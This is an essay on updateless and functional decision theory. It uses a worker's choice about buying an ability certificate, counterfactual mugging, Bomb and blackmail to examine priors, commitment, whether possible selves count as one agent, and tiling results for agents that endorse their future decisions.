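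The simplest reason for her to refuse would be that she committed herself to refusing before she knew her ability. The commitment was then worth 5 to her on average, and now she is only keeping it. Even a follower of CDT could have made it, if making it would have caused employers to pay untested workers more. But a worker who never made the commitment isn't bound by it, even if she is sure that she would have made it had she thought of it.

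Consistency over time is a less demanding ground, since it requires only an earlier plan. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan when her present preferences favour dropping it. Some defend not reopening a question. Others defend following a decision procedure that serves her well overall, even when it leads her to act against her preferences. These arguments could help a worker who once planned to refuse, but not one who has always known that she was able and so never had such a plan.

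A variant of counterfactual mugging isolates this problem. Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. It now asks for $100 because the sky is blue. Nobody has ever had a reason to commit to paying, because everyone has always known the colour of the sky.

One argument supports paying even here. If the sky had been green, nobody who grew up under a blue sky would exist, but Omega could still have worked out what such a person would decide and rewarded the green-sky people accordingly. Suppose this merely possible person would reason that she is conscious, that her world is therefore the actual one, and that she can ignore the other. The green-sky people would then lose $10,000 because of how someone who did not exist would have reasoned. An actual person cannot be the only one to reason this way, because her merely possible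 counterpart would do the same.

The argument carries over to the certificate. When a worker is less able, her wage depends on what an able version of her would have done, although no able version exists. So the way able workers reason matters when she is less able. But this doesn't explain why a worker who knows that she is able should care what happens in that case. A critic can accept the whole argument and still reply that when an actual person infers that her world is actual, she is right.

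Even someone who has always known that the sky is blue could not have known, before hearing of the deal, whether Omega charges people under a blue sky and rewards them under a green one, or the reverse. If these were equally likely, a policy of paying when asked was worth 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950 to her. Similarly, a worker who has always known that she is good with figures may not have known whether employers would test for that or for something she does badly. Both can then appeal to a real uncertainty in their past, but they still need a reason to act on it now that it is resolved.

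### Caring about worlds that are not actual

A worker might simply care what happens in other possible worlds, perhaps because she thinks they are as real as this one. This reason for refusing requires no earlier commitment or plan. How much she has to care depends on the price. If she counts each unit of income in the other world as w units in her own, she should refuse when 25w > 15, so w must be above 0.6. The threshold is 0.96 at a price of 1 and 0.04 at a price of 24. A fully updateless agent uses a w of 1.

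Caring less about worlds where the deciding self does not exist can have strange results when an agent's policy affects which worlds she exists in, even though it seems a natural compromise. Suppose a woman wakes in the year 2100 after a long suspension, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time hands her a button that costs her $100 to press. He hands it over only if humanity has flourished and he predicted that she would press, or humanity has died out and he predicted that she wouldn't. Her prior is that the two fates are equally likely.

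Given that she has the button, the probability that humanity has flourished is 99% if she presses it and 1% if she doesn't. Suppose she values humanity's survival at $1,000,000. If she updates on having the button and treats her choice as evidence, pressing looks worth $989,900 and not pressing looks worth $10,000. But pressing saves nobody, since by her prior humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing under either policy, and a policy of pressing costs her 1/2 × $100 = $50 on average.

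An updateless agent does not press the button. Neither does a CDT agent who updates, since she knows that pressing has no effect on humanity's fate. The example is therefore an argument against combining updating with evidential reasoning, not against all updating.

It is also a problem for the compromise. Suppose the woman keeps her prior but multiplies the value of any world where she never gets the button by w. She then presses if 0.98 × (1 − w) × $1,000,000 is more than $100, so she presses unless w is above about 0.9999. She could avoid this by discounting only her own welfare in those worlds and counting humanity's in full. But the able worker gives up her own income for the sake of her own income in another world, so she will buy the certificate if she heavily discounts her welfare there.

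### Which prior to use

An agent who chooses by her prior has to decide which of her beliefs belong to it. Let the employer's prior that the worker is able stay at 1/2, and let her own be q. If she always refuses, she gets 75 whether or not she is able. If she buys when able, she expects

q × 90 + (1 − q) × 50 = 50 + 40q

Refusing is better only if q is below 0.625. At a q of 0.7, buying when able is worth 78, and at a q of 1, it is worth 90. For a price of f below 25, the threshold is 25/(50 − f):

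| Price of the certificate | She refuses if her own prior is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.625 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.96 |

The verdict therefore depends on how much of her knowledge she sets aside. Suppose she sets aside the fact that she is able but remembers that her school marks were good. If able pupils get good marks 80% of the time and less able ones 40% of the time, her probability of being able is 2/3, and she should buy. If she sets aside the marks as well, the probability is 1/2, and she should refuse. Remembering any evidence that favours her being able by more than 5 to 3 changes the verdict from refusing to buying.

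This assumes that the employer hasn't seen the marks. If he has, his prior is also 2/3, and he pays her 83.3 if he knows that she always refuses. Buying when she can is worth 76.7, so she should refuse. The answer changes when she uses evidence that he doesn't.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines a version of counterfactual mugging that suggests which evidence to use. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin, asking for $10 if it lands on one side and offering a $100 reward if it lands on the other. In Version A, Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after the practice tosses she actually saw. She should then use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of the side on which Omega asks for money is below 10/11. In Version B, Omega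 bases the reward on how likely she is to pay across all the practice tosses she might have seen, and she should pay regardless of what she saw.

If the first 18 tosses all land on the side where Omega asks, that side has a 19/20 probability of coming up next. In Version A, paying is then worth 1/20 × $100 − 19/20 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. In Version B she still pays. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent acts as if she had updated on exactly the information that Omega's reasoning depends on. By this standard, the worker should take her marks into account if the employer responds to them, and set aside what only she knows. If she and the employer started from the same prior, her q will then match his, and refusing is the best policy.

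If a worker was never unsure of her ability, a q of 1/2 does not match anything she once believed. She might appeal to an ur-prior, the probabilities an agent would have before any evidence. Barnett notes that objective Bayesians think every agent has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to differ between agents. A subjective Bayesian whose ur-prior for being able was 0.7 could therefore buy the certificate without violating any updateless principle.

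She might instead adopt the employer's prior and treat herself as a random member of the population. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves, and the comparison fits this worker well because she follows the rule that would be best for someone who could be anyone in the group. This can be a good reason to act, but it is closer to a principle of fairness than to a claim about what she should have expected.

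Her prior must also include how she came to face the choice. Barnett considers a psychologist who tosses his coin until it lands on the side where he can ask for money, and only then describes the game. That is a different problem, and Barnett's agent does not pay. An employer could play a similar trick. He could tell able applicants that refusing the test protects their less able selves, while paying every less able worker 50 regardless. He would make 25 on each applicant he persuaded, and their less able selves would gain nothing.

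### Whether the less able self is the same agent

A less able worker's wage depends on what the employer thinks she would have done if she had been able. So when she hopes to benefit from the policy, it matters whether that imagined able worker is really her.

Whether it is natural to think of her as one person who might have been able or unable depends on what else would have been different. It is natural if an accident or lucky training could have changed her ability without changing how she makes decisions. But if the upbringing that would have made her able would also have made her ambitious and competitive, the able version might have bought the certificate.

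To settle whether two agents share a policy, Barnett proposes that an agent's policy is the earliest physical thing that implements its way of deciding. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision procedure on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it. The agents then share one policy, the writing on the board. If the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory" and the students happen to build identical agents, the agents have separate policies that match by coincidence, and neither agent can treat the other's choice as an effect of its own.

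On this account, the worker's two possible selves share a policy if her way of deciding formed before anything determined her ability. Barnett's rule likewise has an agent ignore her observations of whatever happened after her policy formed and before she acts. A worker who became able through later training should therefore ignore that and refuse to buy. The rule doesn't require a worker whose ability came first to ignore it, so she can treat it as a fixed fact and has a reason to buy.

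Followers of FDT have a more general problem, because they treat a choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, repeats an example from the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different things if a minus sign means "negative" in that country, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive" there. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs, apart from how people interpret it.

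One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the essay is that an agent only needs to be able to infer one output from another. Suppose she plays a prisoner's dilemma in a red room against a twin in a blue room. She imagines a full record of the reasoning that would lead her to cooperate, then swaps "red" and "blue" throughout. The reasoning is still valid, so her twin would cooperate too. The same method works if the twin's program is written in a language that reverses capital and small letters.

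The swap works because nothing in the reasoning depends on the colour of the room. Swapping "able" and "less able" would fail, because only an able worker can buy the certificate. UDT does not need a swap, because it treats what the worker would do in each case as part of a single policy. This makes the two selves one agent by definition, but the employer still has to find out what that agent would do.

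Even if they are one agent, the able self may not want what refusing provides. In another example from the LessWrong discussion, a man is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the man wants the chooser to give the other copy two scoops, but a chooser who cares only about himself will take the one. The commenter thinks that every decision theory becomes somewhat incoherent when combined with this kind of selfishness.

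The worker has the same difficulty if she wants income only for the person she actually turned out to be. Descriptions of UDT usually give an agent one utility function over all possible worlds, so she counts her less able self's income as her own. The case for refusing therefore rests partly on an assumption about her preferences that a theory of choice cannot supply.

### Whether these theories give bad advice in general

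In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT), illustrates the theory's consequences with a case of blackmail. A man can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, who predicts people very well, though not perfectly, and threatens those she expects to pay. A follower of FDT would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the man can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

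Schwarz also doubts that followers of FDT do better. Among people who receive the threat, those who follow CDT do much better. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive the threat. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would count this, but Schwarz does not think it makes refusing rational for someone who already faces the threat.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make him miserable, but he believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. Schwarz gives no numbers, so suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with a child is worth 60, and never existing is worth nothing. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father might not have had him. If the chance of that is more than 40%, a follower of FDT has the child and gets 60. A follower of CDT with the same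 father stays childless and gets 100.

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn objects that this example punishes people for following FDT rather than for any decision they make. Heighn's opponent answers that these people could have followed CDT and stayed childless. Heighn replies that the choice was whether to have a child, and following CDT was not one of the options. This is a fair defence of the man's decision, but it doesn't help an engineer choose which theory to build into an agent.

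Schwarz suggests another way to get the benefits of FDT. A CDT follower who is too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. We can treat the certificate example the same way. Suppose there are 100 less able workers and 100 able ones, half of the able ones already go without certificates, and employers pay workers without certificates their true average of 66.7. If one more able worker goes without, the average rises to about 66.9. She loses about 23, while the other 150 workers without certificates gain about 33 between them. The net gain of 10 is the price of the certificate.

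A follower of CDT would therefore decline if she gave the other workers' income more than about 70% of the weight she gave her own. The people who benefit exist, so her reason for declining doesn't depend on a counterfactual self or an employer who can work out her policy. Few people care that much about strangers' wages, but probably few care that much about wages in non-actual worlds either.

Bentham's Bulldog relies on a more extreme case from MacAskill, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right one costs $100 and the left one is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left one if she expected the agent to take the right one. Her failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and put a bomb in the left box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

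A follower of FDT takes the left box and burns to death. Under the prior, that policy carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, while the alternative almost always costs $100. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it might be good to be disposed to take the left box, but denies that this makes taking it rational for someone who can see the bomb. Defenders usually answer that an agent with this disposition would almost never see the bomb.

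The able worker cannot give that answer. In Bomb and in blackmail, a policy of refusing makes the bad situation unlikely to arise. Her policy has no effect on whether she is able, so she has a 50% chance of being the one who loses by it. Her loss is also only 15. People who accept FDT's advice in Bomb because the situation is so improbable cannot use that reason to decline the certificate. To decline it, they would also have to accept paying in counterfactual mugging, where the coin lands on the losing side half the time.

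Bentham's Bulldog's other main complaint is that FDT is too vague to guide decisions. Unless a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, the theory doesn't determine what he would have predicted if her algorithm had given a different output. Using ordinary statistical correlation instead would turn FDT into an updateless form of EDT, whose followers give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, acknowledges that fully specifying the theory will require accounts of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are.

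A more practical form of FDT does not need such a theory. An agent starts with the act that CDT would recommend. She then looks for parts of the world that seem to compute the same thing as her decision, using the ordinary methods by which people compare programs or test a claimed predictor. If she finds one, she works out which policy would be best if the match were real, and weights that policy's value by the probability that the match is real. She adopts the policy only if it beats the CDT act. She would count a simulation of herself as a match, but not a gene that merely correlates with her choice, because no test would show the gene changing with her decision.

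For the worker, the match would be between her policy and the employer's model of it. Refusing is worth 75 if the match is real and 50 if it isn't, because she then gets 50 for silence whatever she would have done. Buying when able is worth 70 either way, so she should refuse only if the probability that the match is real is above 80%.

This version also treats Bomb as a game. The predictor resembles a criminal who encrypts a company's data only if he expects it to pay a ransom. A company that never pays will suffer if he misjudges it, but it will face very few attacks. Game theorists have long debated whether an agent should carry out a commitment once it no longer benefits her, as with a promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The comparison makes FDT's advice more familiar, but someone who thinks retaliating would be pointless can say the same about taking the left box.

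*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers the charge that followers of FDT can also lose money. One predictor could reward people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but another could reward people who would take one. The essay argues that such cases cancel out, leaving those in which the agent understands her situation and others respond only to what she would do. This works only if the mirrored cases are equally likely, which nobody has shown for the real world. A commenter suggests that the dispute is about two questions: which act is best in this situation, and which algorithm is best across all situations. The commenter adds that the best algorithm sometimes doesn't produce the best act.

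### Reading the theories as theories of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* develops a similar idea. Almost everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. A person could therefore make one general commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. She would then act much like a follower of FDT, but she would do so to keep her commitment and would not have to say that paying for a past prediction is rational in itself.

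In the comments, Wei Dai objects to giving up the word "rational" so easily. Before accepting that people should force their future selves to be irrational, he wants to rule out a simpler theory on which they should always do what is rational. The author replies that rationality might have two sides, one about choosing and one about committing. The author also doesn't think the commitment reading is the whole truth. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, an introduction to the series, argues that the full theory requires claims about what exists.

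Whether the able worker should refuse the certificate depends on when she is supposed to have made the commitment. One commenter proposes any time before she had an experience that told her she would face the problem. This works well for XOR blackmail, where someone can imagine committing before the letter came, even if her house already had termites. But a worker who knew she was able before she heard of the test would have had no reason, at that point, to commit to refusing it in particular, so by this rule she should buy the certificate.

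The general commitment is still useful if she makes it today. Suppose she expects to face ten tests of other abilities, on the same terms as this one, and has no idea how she would do. Committing to refuse all ten is worth 10 × 5 = 50 to her. Adding the test she knows she would pass reduces the total to 35, so she should leave it out unless employers would stop trusting a rule with an exception.

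### How much to learn before committing

An agent who commits early keeps the benefits of choosing by her prior, but she may commit to something foolish because she knows too little. If she waits, she can choose better, but others may exploit how she responds to what she learns. This trade-off is sharpest when several agents each try to commit first.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose they get 2 each if both swerve and −10 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each driver can either visibly commit to keep going or wait to see what the other does. Suppose that a driver who waits swerves if the other has committed, and that both swerve if both wait. If the other driver commits with probability x, committing is worth 3 − 13x on average and waiting is worth 2 − x, so a driver should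 commit if x is below 1/12. If both drivers reason this way quickly and each thinks the other is unlikely to commit, both commit and they crash.

Just thinking about the other driver could make her less willing to commit, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought much. An updateless agent can learn things without abandoning her policy, but she still has to choose the policy using some set of beliefs, and a driver who chose hers after three seconds' thought may have chosen one that leads to a crash. She cannot avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

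Demski and colleagues describe a related problem for agents with limited computing power. A reasoner who has not had time to think might believe almost anything, so it is doubtful whether she should keep the commitments she would have made then. They want such an agent to act as if she had updated whenever that would benefit her, but they have not worked out how to build one. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for these agents, which Demski and colleagues describe as not very good.

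The trade-off is milder for the worker. She can set aside what she knows about her own ability and still learn all she can about employers. Suppose half of them work out each applicant's policy and the other half assume that every able worker buys. She averages 62.5 if she always refuses and 70 if she buys whenever she is an able worker. If she finds out which kind of employer she faces and refuses only with the first, she averages 72.5. Both kinds of employer then break even on average. But an employer of the second kind would gain 25 on average by passing for the first, since she would refuse and he would pay her 50 for work worth 75. She therefore needs a way to tell them apart that he can't fake.

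### Agents who endorse their own future decisions

One attraction of updateless theories is that an agent who follows one should not want to become a different sort of agent. A follower of CDT who expects to face Newcomb's problem, by contrast, would rewrite herself to take one box if she could. Demski and colleagues study when agents avoid such conflicts with their later selves. In their terms, an agent trusts her later self if she would not modify that self given the chance, and a set of properties "tiles" if agents who have them never want to change them.

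Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which selects a whole policy at once. It assumes that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well she does, so nobody punishes her for how she thinks. For any policy that includes rewriting herself, there is another under which she behaves in exactly the same way but never rewrites herself. By the assumption, the two are equally good, so she never strictly prefers to modify herself.

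Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent who chooses everything in one calculation has no need to trust a later self. A realistic agent works out what to do as situations arise, and cannot predict exactly what she will decide. They therefore turn to Dai's original theory, UDT 1.0, in which an agent chooses one output at a time. This agent also has no desire to modify herself if she never gets stuck because she fails to coordinate with herself. But assuming this comes close to assuming that her decisions are good.

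A third theorem weakens that assumption, so that the agent knows her later self will follow UDT 1.0 but not which act this will lead to. But it covers only modifications that change a single response to a single observation. It also requires that her estimate of how good her later choice will be is at least as high as it would be if she already knew the choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

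The theorems hold for any prior. A worker who starts with a q of 0.5 declines the certificate, while one who starts with a q of 0.7 buys it when able. Neither wants to change how she decides. If a worker does not already choose by her prior, the results also give her no reason to start. Once she updates and knows that she is able, she expects that rewriting herself to refuse would only lose her 15.
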